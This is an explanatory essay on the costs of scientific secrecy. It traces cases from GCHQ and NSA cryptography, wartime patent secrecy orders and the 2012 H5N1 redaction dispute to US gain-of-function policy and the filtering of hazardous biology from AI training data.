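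Chance could also account for much of the gap. Suppose that both secrets had the same constant rate of rediscovery, as in the simple model. The probability that the longer-lived of two such secrets lasts at least *R* times as long as the other is:

P = 2 / (1 + *R*)

Sixteen years is about 2.7 times six. Even if the two findings had been equally easy to rediscover, the probability of a gap this large would be about 55 percent. The history of FEAL is better evidence than the dates alone that something about DES delayed the outsiders.

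### Secrets that nobody can count

These discoveries are in the table because outsiders rediscovered them and the original discoverers then disclosed their earlier work, so the table can't include discoveries that are still secret. Suppose government agencies made ten discoveries in 1974, academics rediscovered five of them after an average of six years, and the other five are still secret in 2026. A historian would find only the first five and report that discoveries were kept secret for an average of six years, although the average for all ten is already 29 years and rising.

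The rules for releasing secrets make the bias worse. Ellis writes that cryptographers may normally reveal a secret only after showing that secrecy has no further benefit. This allows the release of discoveries that outsiders have already published, but not of those that still let an agency read foreign messages. In an older example from Singh, the Victorian computer pioneer Charles Babbage broke the Vigenère cipher, and the British government apparently kept this secret so that it could read enemy messages during the Crimean War.

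Some short-lived secrets are missing as well. Cocks's three years and four months would not be in the table if GCHQ had never made its announcement, and other agencies may have made discoveries in secret and said nothing when academics later published them. In the early 1980s Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, claimed that his agency had discovered public-key methods in the early 1970s, but Campbell reports that nobody has substantiated this. The review in Cryptolog counts against the claim, because an NSA employee writing in secret would have had every reason to mention the agency's own discovery, but the review credited GCHQ. Overall, the known cases probably make secrets look shorter-lived than they are, but there is no way to tell by how much.

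### Who gained, and who was exposed?

GCHQ gained very little from hiding public-key cryptography. It had no system in use to protect, so secrecy could at most stop other countries from building one. The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars* describes a meeting in 1982 at which Ellis told Diffie, "you did more with it than we did". According to Schneier (1998), the first military device to use the technique, a secure telephone, did not appear until the mid-1980s.

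Campbell argues that the secrecy made the world less safe. He describes a leading American designer of systems for verifying arms control treaties who first read about digital signatures in *Scientific American* and started work immediately. By 1986 American monitoring equipment around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan was using RSA. But GCHQ had not invented digital signatures, so it could not have published what the designer needed. If it had published Ellis's idea in 1970, academics might have thought of signatures several years sooner, though computers would still have been too slow for most uses. Cocks dates the first commercial products to about 1985, eight years after RSA became public.

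Secrecy had a clearer beneficiary in the case of differential cryptanalysis, because for sixteen years the NSA knew of a powerful attack that designers elsewhere could not read about. DES users also benefited, without knowing it, because their cipher already had a defence against it.

People who used other ciphers had no such protection. Biham and Shamir report that their attack could break versions of several ciphers with a limited number of rounds, including FEAL, Khafre, REDOC-II, LOKI and IBM's own earlier cipher, Lucifer. FEAL's designers had described it as better than DES in several respects. Until 1990, anyone using such a cipher was exposed to whoever already knew the technique, though Coppersmith does not say whether anyone took advantage of this.

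Designers who started from DES could also remove its protection by accident. Ingrid Schaumüller-Bichl proposed a faster variant that handled larger blocks of text, and claimed it was just as secure. Biham and Shamir later found an attack on the version she recommended. She could read the full design of DES but not the reasons for it, so she could not have known which parts were safe to change.

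## What does secrecy cost the rest of a field?

The equation that Wiener's colleagues had to rediscover and the cipher that Schaumüller-Bichl unknowingly weakened are isolated examples, so they can't show how much secrecy usually harms the rest of a field. The best measurement comes from American patents in the Second World War, when the government made thousands of separate inventions secret and then released nearly all of them at once.

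### Patents in the Second World War

In July 1940 Congress authorised the US Patent Office to issue secrecy orders, which forbid an inventor to disclose a patent application's contents and put the patent on hold. Examiners sent defence-related applications to reviewers from the military and other wartime agencies, and one reviewer's recommendation was enough for an order. Inventors could not appeal. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, the economist Daniel Gross (2022) cites an Army count of 11,182 orders up to mid-June 1945 and puts the final total at about 11,200, or roughly one for every 25 applications. The orders covered radar and cryptography, but also synthetic rubber and fuel production.

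Gross could not just compare secret inventions with open ones, because officials had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy. Later patents cited the secret inventions more than one and a half times as often as typical inventions from the same field and year. He therefore compared how firms' patenting changed after the war, depending on the share of their wartime applications that had become secret. To study individual inventions, he used differences in how long secrecy lasted. The Patent Office cancelled most of the remaining secrecy orders on 30 November 1945, so an order on an application from 1940 could last five years, while one on an application from 1945 lasted only months. He left out the atomic bomb project's patents, which stayed secret.

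The table gives his estimates for firms. Each is the change, in percentage points, in a firm's chance of patenting anything in a given field if all its wartime applications in that field became secret rather than almost none.

| Firms | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −27 | −30 | −25 |
| No government research contract in the war | −40 | −38 | −26 |
| Government research contract in the war | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
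| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −67 | −65 | −40 |
| 20 or more patents before 1940 | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Small firms thus tended to leave fields in which the government had made their inventions secret, and many had not returned 15 years later. They may have kept inventing but held the results as trade secrets. Gross thinks this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because large firms would find it easier to switch to trade secrets, and they hardly reacted.

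To see whether secrecy also kept products off the market, he searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for terms that had first appeared in the titles of wartime chemical patents. About 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical catalogue. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. This evidence comes from one company, and other products may have served the same purposes in the meantime.

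Other inventors also built less on inventions that stayed secret for longer. Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940, after allowing for the general difference between those years. The gap came from other firms' patents, since secrecy had no such effect on how often firms cited their own earlier work, which they could still read. It appeared in patents filed three or four years after the secret one and then faded. Gross describes this as a lost generation of inventions rather than a permanent loss of the ideas.

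He found no loss of citations for government contractors. They could ask permission to share a secret invention with suppliers, so need-to-know access may have prevented some of the damage from secrecy. But contractors also had a guaranteed customer and colleagues in the same programme, and the study can't separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of access.

The citation data have a gap too, because the Patent Office only began printing citations in February 1947. Gross got similar results without citations by counting how often later patent titles used new words from secret patents. A harder problem is that he compared inventions with each other and firms with each other, so his results can't show what happened to a field as a whole. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly before and after the war. They might have grown faster without the orders, but there is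 no good comparison to test this.

The secrecy orders seem to have kept the inventions out of public view. New words from the titles of secret patents were no more common in books than other new words until 1945, when their use jumped. Other wartime censorship probably helped hide the inventions, and word counts can't show what German or Soviet intelligence knew.

### The Invention Secrecy Act

At a meeting in August 1945, some of the officials who ran the programme worried that a peacetime version would drive invention underground and slow technical progress. Congress still created one with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The act allowed inventors to appeal and limited each secrecy order to a year, renewable by the agency that had requested it. But orders issued during a national emergency could run without review until six months after the emergency ended, and the emergency that President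 Truman had declared in December 1950 remained in force for 27 years.

The House Committee on Government Operations concluded in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) that the system of patent secrecy orders ran itself "like an automated lighthouse". If the head of a defence agency believed that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office had to issue an order, and no court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate. Inventors could claim compensation, but the Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945, against more than 41,000 orders requested by the armed services' patent board. The small number of claims may not show that the orders did little damage, because most of the 41,000 probably concerned inventions by the government or its contractors, and the defence agencies argued that an inventor who had hoped to sell only to the government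 lost nothing if it did not buy.

Orders could also outlast their purpose. In 1963 the Patent Office imposed one on radar-absorbing tiles that the Conductron Corporation made for a military aircraft. The tiles themselves were classified, and by 1970 the company had 27,000 pounds of classified scrap. Burning it would have left residue that made the furnace classified too. The Air Force declassified the tiles that September, partly to avoid a disposal bill of about $650,000. Conductron had said the tiles would be ideal for certain civilian uses, but the secrecy order stayed in place until February 1975.

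The Act is still in force. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy 2018* reports Patent Office figures of 5,792 orders in effect at the end of September 2018. Officials had imposed 85 new orders that year and cancelled 77, only about 1.3 percent of existing orders. A speaker in the video *Your patent sucks* gives the latest count as 6,543. He says only 18 new orders in fiscal 2025 were "John Doe" orders, the official term for those imposed on private inventors with no government connection. New orders are now much rarer than during the war. Gross counts 1,171 between 2005 and 2015, or about one for every 5,000 applications.

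### The NSA and academic cryptographers

The Invention Secrecy Act does not cover an academic who publishes a discovery without applying for a patent. NSA officials therefore had few legal means of stopping university researchers when they took up cryptography in the 1970s. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, warning that papers due at a coming symposium might break the law on arms exports, which treated some cryptography as a munition. Meyer worked for the NSA but gave only his home address.

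The society went ahead anyway, according to Mitchel Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982). Professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing. The government took no action, and a Senate committee later found that Meyer had written on his own initiative. But the threat had still led those students to give up presenting their own work.

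The NSA did use its powers when researchers applied for patents. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device. In spring 1978 he received a secrecy order that threatened him with two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. It gave no reason or duration. He protested, his chancellor appealed to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which had funded the work, and newspapers covered the story. The Patent Office withdrew the order in June. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, called the order a bureaucratic error by middle managers, because the material had already appeared in the open literature.

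Inman personally approved another order that spring, on a voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and three colleagues had invented. It worked with telephones and CB radios and, according to TIME, cost about $100. According to a declassified NSA history, quoted in a reader comment on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), the agency's research and communications security divisions opposed the order, and one official argued that so many similar systems were already public that it was too late to keep the technology secret. The division that intercepted foreign messages wanted the order, and Inman decided to "err on the side of national security". After more protests, the Patent Office lifted the order in October.

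Neither order protected much that was secret, and both drew national attention to the inventions. The inventors lost months, but the larger effect was probably on other researchers, who learned that they could be threatened with prison for an invention built from published techniques.

### Inman's case for restraint

Inman broke with the NSA's habit of public silence to defend its position in a 1978 interview with *Science* and a speech in January 1979. The agency could read foreign messages only because some foreign ciphers had weaknesses. He argued that if academics found and published the same weaknesses, foreign governments would improve their ciphers. Academics might also discover principles that the NSA relied on in its own equipment. Wallerstein explains that this second risk mattered because some American cipher machines still in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World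 War, and the agency was designing new ones to last until 2030.

Differential cryptanalysis, which the NSA was then keeping secret, shows that the danger to its codebreaking was real. Inman also said that stopping outside research would be a disservice to everyone and that any limits on publication inside the United States should be narrow. But he said he could not give more detail without revealing secrets, so his audience could not judge how narrow the limits could be.

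Davida answered that the greater danger was electronic spying on businesses, which needed good ciphers to protect themselves. Inman later partly agreed. *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015), a post on the security company F-Secure's blog, quotes him as saying that he would have been interested in how quickly the researchers could make their systems available, rather than in preventing damage to the NSA's intelligence collection.

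### Research grants and voluntary review

The dispute spread from publications to funding in 1980. The NSF had agreed to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment, and that summer Inman objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA. The NSA offered to fund Adleman directly. He refused because he feared losing the money if he wouldn't let the agency classify his results. Rivest pointed out that Adleman studied what makes a computation hard or easy, a basic question in computer science, and worried that officials were stretching the definition of cryptography to cover it.

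The NSF funded Adleman in December, on condition that he show it any results that might need classification and wait up to 60 days for a decision before publishing. MIT, Rivest's university, rejected similar wording, and Rivest did not get his grant until September 1981. The delay may have done him little harm, since he had mistakenly applied for renewal a year early, according to the House committee's report.

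Meanwhile, the American Council on Education had set up a group of mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators, along with the NSA's chief lawyer, to look for a compromise. The group considered compulsory review of all cryptography papers before publication and rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearance and could not assess the need for secrecy. In 1981 it proposed a voluntary system. Authors would send papers to the NSA when they sent them to a journal, and the agency could ask for changes or delays, explaining why as far as possible. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, but nobody had to accept the result.

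Davida was the only member to dissent. He thought that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied to real systems, and that a voluntary arrangement might lead to a compulsory one.

Wallerstein reports that authors had submitted about 46 papers by 1982 and that the NSA had considered two, or about 4 percent, sensitive. *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* (1988), by the computer scientist Susan Landau, counts 35 papers by 1982 but also mentions two with requested changes. By 1988 the total had passed 500. The agency would no longer give exact figures and said only that it had asked for changes in "a small number". At least one researcher had dropped a paper at the agency's request.

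### A secrecy order on a public result

The Invention Secrecy Act remained in force alongside voluntary review, as the Israeli scientists Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir discovered in 1987. They had devised a practical way for people to prove their identity using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about it. A smart card could use the method to prove it was genuine without giving a dishonest shopkeeper any information he could use to impersonate its owner.

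Shamir and his colleagues applied for an American patent on their work on 9 July 1986. That summer they gave talks about it in Israel, Europe and the United States, including one at the International Congress of Mathematicians in California. On 6 January 1987, three days before its deadline, the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order at the Army's request. The order required the inventors to warn every American who had learned of the work and to report every foreigner who had. They had submitted a paper to a conference in New York, so Shamir had to tell the organisers to destroy their copies.

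Landau traces the order to a phrase in the application about potential military uses, which obliged the Patent Office to send the application to all the defence agencies. According to Defense Department spokesmen, the Army's reviewers did not know that the inventors were foreigners or that the work was already public. The NSA's cryptographers knew both facts, but nobody had told them about the order. After American computer scientists and a *New York Times* reporter telephoned the NSA, the Patent Office cancelled the order within two days, though it took another month and a half to tell Shamir officially. He gave his talk in May to about 300 people and thanked "the NSA guys" for their help behind the scenes.

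The inventors escaped because they had well-connected colleagues and the result was too widely known to hide. A lone inventor who had told nobody would have had neither advantage.

### How secrecy spreads to neighbouring work

Feige, Fiat and Shamir could not have known in advance that their work would count as secret. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the government has not released its current criteria for secrecy orders. The government has a reason to withhold them, because an exact description of what is sensitive would tell other countries where to look. The problem is worse in basic research. An official who wants to protect one method of breaking ciphers can't tell a mathematician which theorem to avoid without giving away part of the method. The official can only name a broader subject, and the mathematician has to stay away from all of it or risk discovering the secret.

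Researchers may avoid a subject they know is risky. Adleman could turn down the NSA's money because he had another source, but a young researcher might have changed topic instead. The best evidence for this reaction is Gross's finding that small firms left fields where they had received many secrecy orders. The evidence from cryptography is weaker. Landau reports that some computer scientists found even voluntary review chilling, but nobody seems to have counted the projects they gave up.

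Work that does continue suffers because outsiders cannot check the hidden result, as Williamson found at GCHQ, or build on it. The drop in citations that Gross found measures the inventions people did not make because they had not read about an earlier one.

Defenders of voluntary review could reply that none of this visibly harmed academic cryptography. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) reports that the system was still running, that the NSA had asked for only a few changes, and that there seemed to be no long-term chilling effect. Landau had also found that the early fears of suppressed research and lost civilian funding had not come true. In these years the field produced zero-knowledge proofs and many of the other ideas in modern cryptography.

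This is good evidence that a light form of pre-publication review can leave a field healthy. It is weaker evidence that review does no damage, because a count of submitted papers leaves out those that people decided not to write. The researchers most opposed to review could also refuse to submit anything. The system may also have done little damage because it kept little secret. Biham and Shamir, who worked in Israel, published differential cryptanalysis while the system was in operation. NSA officials worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, because journals and the agency received each manuscript at the same time.

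Wallerstein also doubted that the arrangement would be easy to copy. In 1982 cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who mostly knew one another and published fewer than 100 papers a year. The reviewers at the NSA were also experts in the subject. He thought the government would find it far harder to judge the possible effects of a single paper in most other sciences.

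## Can dangerous details be cut out of published biology?

Wallerstein doubted that paper-by-paper review would work as well outside cryptography. A test came in biology in late 2011, when American government advisers reviewed two unpublished papers on bird flu. They recommended redaction, which means publishing a paper without its sensitive details, so that readers would learn that a dangerous result was possible but not how to reproduce it. Six months later, both papers were public with those details included.

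### Why scientists made bird flu more contagious

H5N1 is an influenza virus that circulates in birds and occasionally infects people. By 2012 it had killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it, although the true share is probably lower because mild cases often go unreported. It rarely spread between people, and virologists did not know whether it could evolve to do so easily. The answer mattered to governments deciding how much to spend on preparing for an H5N1 pandemic.

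Two teams looked for the answer through gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter an infectious agent or toxin so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. Scientists usually do this to anticipate how the agent or toxin might evolve and to prepare vaccines and drugs. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo led the other. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both projects. Each team produced a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as a stand-in for people.

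Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. The auditorium was packed with scientists and policymakers, according to Scientific American's *Deadly Pandemic Bird Flu Details Finally Are Made Public*, so many people knew the results existed three months before the government's advisers announced what they wanted to withhold.

### The December advice

The advisers sat on the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an independent expert committee. On 20 December the NIH announced that the board wanted the journals, *Science* and *Nature*, to publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government agreed and passed on the advice, which was not binding. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements, including an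 article in which the board's members explained their unanimous advice. They wanted the basic result published so that health officials could start preparing for a virus that might arise naturally. But they feared that the details would help some person, organisation or government make a similar virus, which could do catastrophic harm. They called their advice unprecedented in the life sciences and compared their position with that of the nuclear physicists in the 1940s.

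According to Butler's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, a report for *Nature*, the board also worried that publishing the full papers would prompt more laboratories to work on the viruses, and that one of these laboratories might accidentally let a virus escape. Redaction could reduce this risk even if experts could work out the missing details, because a laboratory that would repeat a fully described experiment might not bother to reconstruct a redacted one.

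Kawaoka answered in January 2012 that redaction would not stop a determined attacker, because enough information was already public to make such a virus, and that it would make the details harder for legitimate scientists to get. Some of the mutations he had identified had already appeared in wild viruses, and he wanted the people who monitor bird flu to know what to look for. He also revealed that his virus had not killed any ferrets and that existing vaccines and drugs worked against it.

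CIDRAP's *Virus in one controversial H5N1 study wasn't lethal* (2012), a news report from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, says that more than a dozen influenza experts doubted that the monitoring would benefit soon. They pointed out that in the previous year, laboratories around the world had submitted partial genetic sequences from only 160 H5N1 samples to the main public database, often months or years after collecting them. With so little data, nobody could catch a dangerous change in time to stop a pandemic. The experts still valued the work as basic research and as a warning, but a redacted paper would have given the warning too.

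On 20 January, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in experiments on making H5N1 more transmissible, to allow time for discussion. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the pause lasted until January 2013. A dispute over what to print in two papers had stopped a line of research for a year, although other work on H5N1 continued.

### Why need-to-know access failed

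*Science* and *Nature* had agreed to redact the papers only if the US government found a way to send the full versions to researchers and health officials who needed them. In February the World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to Geneva to discuss this and other urgent questions. Most were influenza researchers, and some came from countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and redacted versions under tight security and concluded that redacting these papers was not workable.

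Their main objection was practical. Somebody would have to decide who qualified for access, send the text securely to laboratories around the world, and make sure no recipient passed it on. The scheme would also have to comply with the laws of many countries. The participants did not think anyone could set this up quickly, though they expected other research might need such a system one day. It was also late to start restricting access, because many influenza researchers had already seen the papers, according to the biodefence expert Richard Ebright.

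The participants also noted that knowledgeable scientists could easily work out the removed details, because the methods were not new. Fouchier and Kawaoka had themselves reached similar results by different routes. Under the simple model of rediscovery, this suggests that other good virologists would soon have known the details. The argument is weaker for the people the board had in mind, who might include some who could follow a written procedure but not devise one. Redaction mainly protects against these people, because anyone with too little skill to follow the procedure would gain little even from a full paper. Nobody at either meeting could say how many people could follow the procedure but not devise it.

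The WHO had a diplomatic reason to prefer openness. Countries with H5N1 outbreaks had sent virus samples abroad through its network, and in 2011, after years of difficult negotiation, WHO members had agreed that countries supplying samples should share in the benefits. These countries would have learned from a redacted paper that their virus was dangerous, but not the details that might help them watch for it.

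### The March votes

On 29 and 30 March 2012 the board met again to consider revised versions of both papers. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

Since December, the authors had clarified their results, and the board had seen unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in the wild and received a classified security briefing. The majority now thought the papers would not enable anyone to misuse the research in the near term, because neither team's virus seemed to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. Earlier news accounts had said that Fouchier's virus killed all the ferrets, but his published paper reported that none of the ferrets that caught it through the air had died.

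The majority also gave more weight to the benefits. New field data suggested that knowing the specific changes might help with monitoring. Members feared that if the details were withheld, other countries would think the United States was hiding useful health information and would cooperate less. They still wanted a secure way to share sensitive results, but none existed, so the practical choice was to publish the details or withhold them from almost everyone.

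The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's modified viruses appeared as dangerous as the original strain and that his paper could soon help someone misuse the research. They accepted Kawaoka's paper because he had used less virulent strains. They also doubted that the details would bring much immediate benefit, since wild viruses might evolve along other paths and focusing on the laboratory changes could distract people from more important ones.

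Both sides still accepted redaction in principle. The majority said Fouchier should leave out any further information that would let someone build a virus both highly lethal and airborne. The reversal is therefore weak evidence against redaction in general. The majority had come to think these two papers were less dangerous, and the access system that would have made redaction tolerable had never been built.

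In April the NIH's director, Francis Collins, accepted both recommendations. He wrote in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012) that the information had clear value for public health and had to reach the people who could use it. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 21 June.

### The toxin with a missing sequence

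In October 2013 another group tried redaction, and this time the details stayed out of print for over a year. Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health had found an apparently new form of botulinum toxin, the most poisonous substance known, in a sample from a sick baby. The US government stockpiles antitoxins in case of an attack, but the team reported that the available ones did not work against the new form. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* normally requires authors to put genetic sequences in a public database, but it let the team withhold the toxin's sequence.

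The department told reporters that federal agencies had wanted the sequence withheld. In April 2014 it admitted this was untrue, according to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014). Federal officials had supported publishing the discovery and had mainly wanted the bacterium to test treatments against its toxin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked Arnon for it in 2011 and received it in January 2014. When a German specialist asked for the sequence, Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Arnon's team deleted emails and kept the sequence off its hard drives for fear of hackers.

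The CDC then found that the antitoxin in the national stockpile worked. GBH's *Worries about unusual botulinum toxin prove unfounded* (2014) explains that the toxin was a natural hybrid of two known types, and that the part the immune system recognises was very similar to the same part of one of them. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC's botulism laboratory, guessed that the Californians had tested an older, weaker antitoxin.

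Arnon's team had withheld the sequence pending a treatment, but researchers at the Food and Drug Administration published it in December 2014, after hearing about the CDC's early results. The CDC's own paper followed in June 2015. In a commentary quoted by CIDRAP, Paul Keim, a former chair of the biosecurity board, noted that scientists had to sequence the genome again because the first team never shared it.

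The redaction worked because one laboratory controlled the only known source of the bacterium. Any other competent laboratory could have repeated the sequencing if it had a sample. German physicists likewise lacked the material to repeat the 1941 plutonium measurement. The H5N1 details were harder to keep secret because they came from common methods, two teams had reached similar results, and many colleagues had read the manuscripts. The toxin paper also had only one secret, which was easy to separate from the rest, and a clear condition for ending the secrecy. A reviewer had suggested waiting a year or two until there was a countermeasure and then publishing everything.

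But Arnon's control over the bacterium also delayed the experiment showing that the antitoxin worked, which made the secrecy unnecessary. If the CDC had received a sample when it first asked, it might have done that experiment before the paper came out. Other specialists could not check whether the toxin was new, and laboratories could not develop tests to identify patients poisoned by it. Keim praised the decision to publish the warning without the sequence, but thought the team should have shared the sequence confidentially with other researchers. He suggested that a neutral third party could hold such data, or that a rule could require its release by a fixed date, so that nobody could use secrecy to hold back competitors.

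### From reviewing papers to banning experiments

By the time a manuscript reaches a journal, several people already know the result. The biosecurity board wrote in March 2012 that officials should deal much earlier with dual-use research, which is legitimate research whose results could also do serious harm. American policy has moved in that direction since.

| Date | Measure | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
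| March 2012 | First policy on dual-use research of concern | Agencies review federally funded work on certain dangerous pathogens and toxins |
| 2014 | Policy for research institutions | Institutions with federal funding identify and oversee such work themselves |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | The government suspends funding for some gain-of-function studies |
| 2017 | Guidance on potential pandemic pathogens | Proposals to create or use such pathogens get extra review before funding |
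| May 2024 | Combined policy | More experiments need special review |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Agencies suspend funding for work that may be dangerous gain-of-function research |
| July 2026 | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research | Agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research at all |

The 2024 policy was narrower than an earlier proposal that had worried many scientists, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime advocate of stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus in a *New York Times* article by Zimmer and Mueller (2024), but regretted that the government would not tell the public more about the risky projects. A year later, President Trump issued an executive order calling for a replacement within months. The deadlines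 had passed without one by September 2025, according to the magazine *Reason* (2025).

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026. It lists seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more transmissible or able to infect new hosts. Agencies may not fund research that aims at one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if the result could seriously harm society. A new review body examines borderline proposals to make sure they stay outside the ban. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The H5N1 experiments of 2011 would very probably fall under the ban today.

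The policy asks much less of authors and editors. It says journals "should consider" setting up review procedures and editors "could consider" checking sensitive manuscripts more strictly than usual. Even the NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers went further, because it gave authors a government office to send their work to. The new policy does let funders require a plan for managing sensitive information, which can include warning a journal before submitting a paper. It also tells institutions not to release information that would compromise national security, but it doesn't define that information. The official summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, says the government does not intend to impede publication.

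Banning an experiment leaves no result to redact, but it also closes part of a field, which selective secrecy is supposed to avoid. The microbiologists' society ASM (2026) objected that the policy defines its categories so broadly that it will weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Lipsitch, who favours strict rules, said that the policy could be anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive, depending on how officials apply it. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes him and mentions other scientists who fear that vague wording could block useful studies. Researchers who can't tell what the ban covers may also avoid permitted work close to it, as small firms avoided fields that had attracted secrecy orders.

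Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that the policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even on designs for new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country or institution on a restricted list. The ban applies once somebody proposes to make the agent. A federally funded team could therefore be free to publish a design that it could not get federal money to build. The White House promised to create a group to monitor the overlap between biology and AI.

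At the end of 2026 the policy was only partly in force. It gave agencies 90 days, until mid-October, to set up the review body. It gave them either 120 or 180 days to issue guidance, depending on the passage, so that deadline was either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. The 2025 suspension continues until both the guidance and the review body exist.

A further safeguard works even when the information is public. In June 2026 technology executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, asked Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders and keep records. The executive branch has since designed a screening system, but only for federally funded science, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

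### Leaving hazards out of what AI models learn

It is too late to redact the H5N1 papers, but an AI developer can leave them out of a model's training data. People can still read the papers, but the model is less able to explain them to someone who could not understand them alone.

The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, excluded data on viruses that infect humans. According to *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, such exclusions in the Evo and ESM families of biological models greatly reduced performance on dangerous tasks and left desirable abilities intact. They probably hinder some medical work, since a model trained without data on human viruses should also be less useful for designing vaccines against them.

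In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the approach on language models, focusing on those whose developers publish the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can download such a model and train it further, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A few hundred steps of further training are often enough to undo safeguards that developers add after the main training.

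The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from the full data and others from filtered versions. The filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms typical of hazardous biology. About 92 percent of the documents in the main training data contained fewer than two of them and passed without further checks.
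2. A small AI classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, read the rest and decided which ones were really about the hazardous topics.

The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search had flagged. This removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training data and 9.4 percent in a shorter final phase. Using the classifier reduced the final-phase figure to 5 percent, because it classified nearly half of the flagged documents as harmless.

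The team measured the effect with multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. One sample question concerns the airborne spread of H5N1 in mammals, the subject that had divided the biosecurity board. The unfiltered model answered about half correctly, compared with the quarter expected from guessing. Filtering suppressed this knowledge about as well as the best safeguards added after training, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of hazardous text, more than ten times as much as models with the older safeguards could.

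These results are strong evidence that a model can't easily recover what it never learned. They are weaker evidence about real weapons, because the questions were only a proxy, and about much larger models. A filtered model could also still use dangerous information supplied with a question, for instance through a search tool. No defence the team tried withstood every attack. Filtering keeps a finding out of what the model learns, so it works best for details that are also hard to find elsewhere.

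A model might also infer what its developers removed. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris, although no training document had done so. In the *Progressive* case, the government had argued that people could make similar inferences. Treutlein's team found the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns. O'Brien and colleagues succeeded with small models, but a much larger one might still fill some of the gaps from neighbouring science. Removing more of that science would make this harder, but would also make the model less useful to biologists.

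### Tiered access to biological data

A developer can filter only its own training data, so anyone else can still train a model on whatever is public. Doni Bloomfield, Jassi Pannu and colleagues therefore propose in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, 2026) that governments and research funders restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data and leave almost everything else open. They would sort data into five levels by how much it could help an AI model acquire dangerous abilities, with stricter controls at each higher level. According to The Cognitive Revolution, about 1 percent of data would face restrictions.

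The proposal suits new data better than old, because nobody can withdraw a sequence that thousands of laboratories have already downloaded. It also depends on need-to-know access, which nobody could set up for the H5N1 papers in 2012. Setting up such access could be easier with years of preparation than it was in the middle of a dispute. CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccine development, already plans tiered access to its own collection of pathogen data and biological AI tools, with stricter identity checks for riskier material.

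Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, writes that nobody has yet settled whether it would be enough to control data about human pathogens, or whether controls would have to cover much more of biology. If models can learn the dangerous patterns from animal viruses, for example, the 1 percent could grow.

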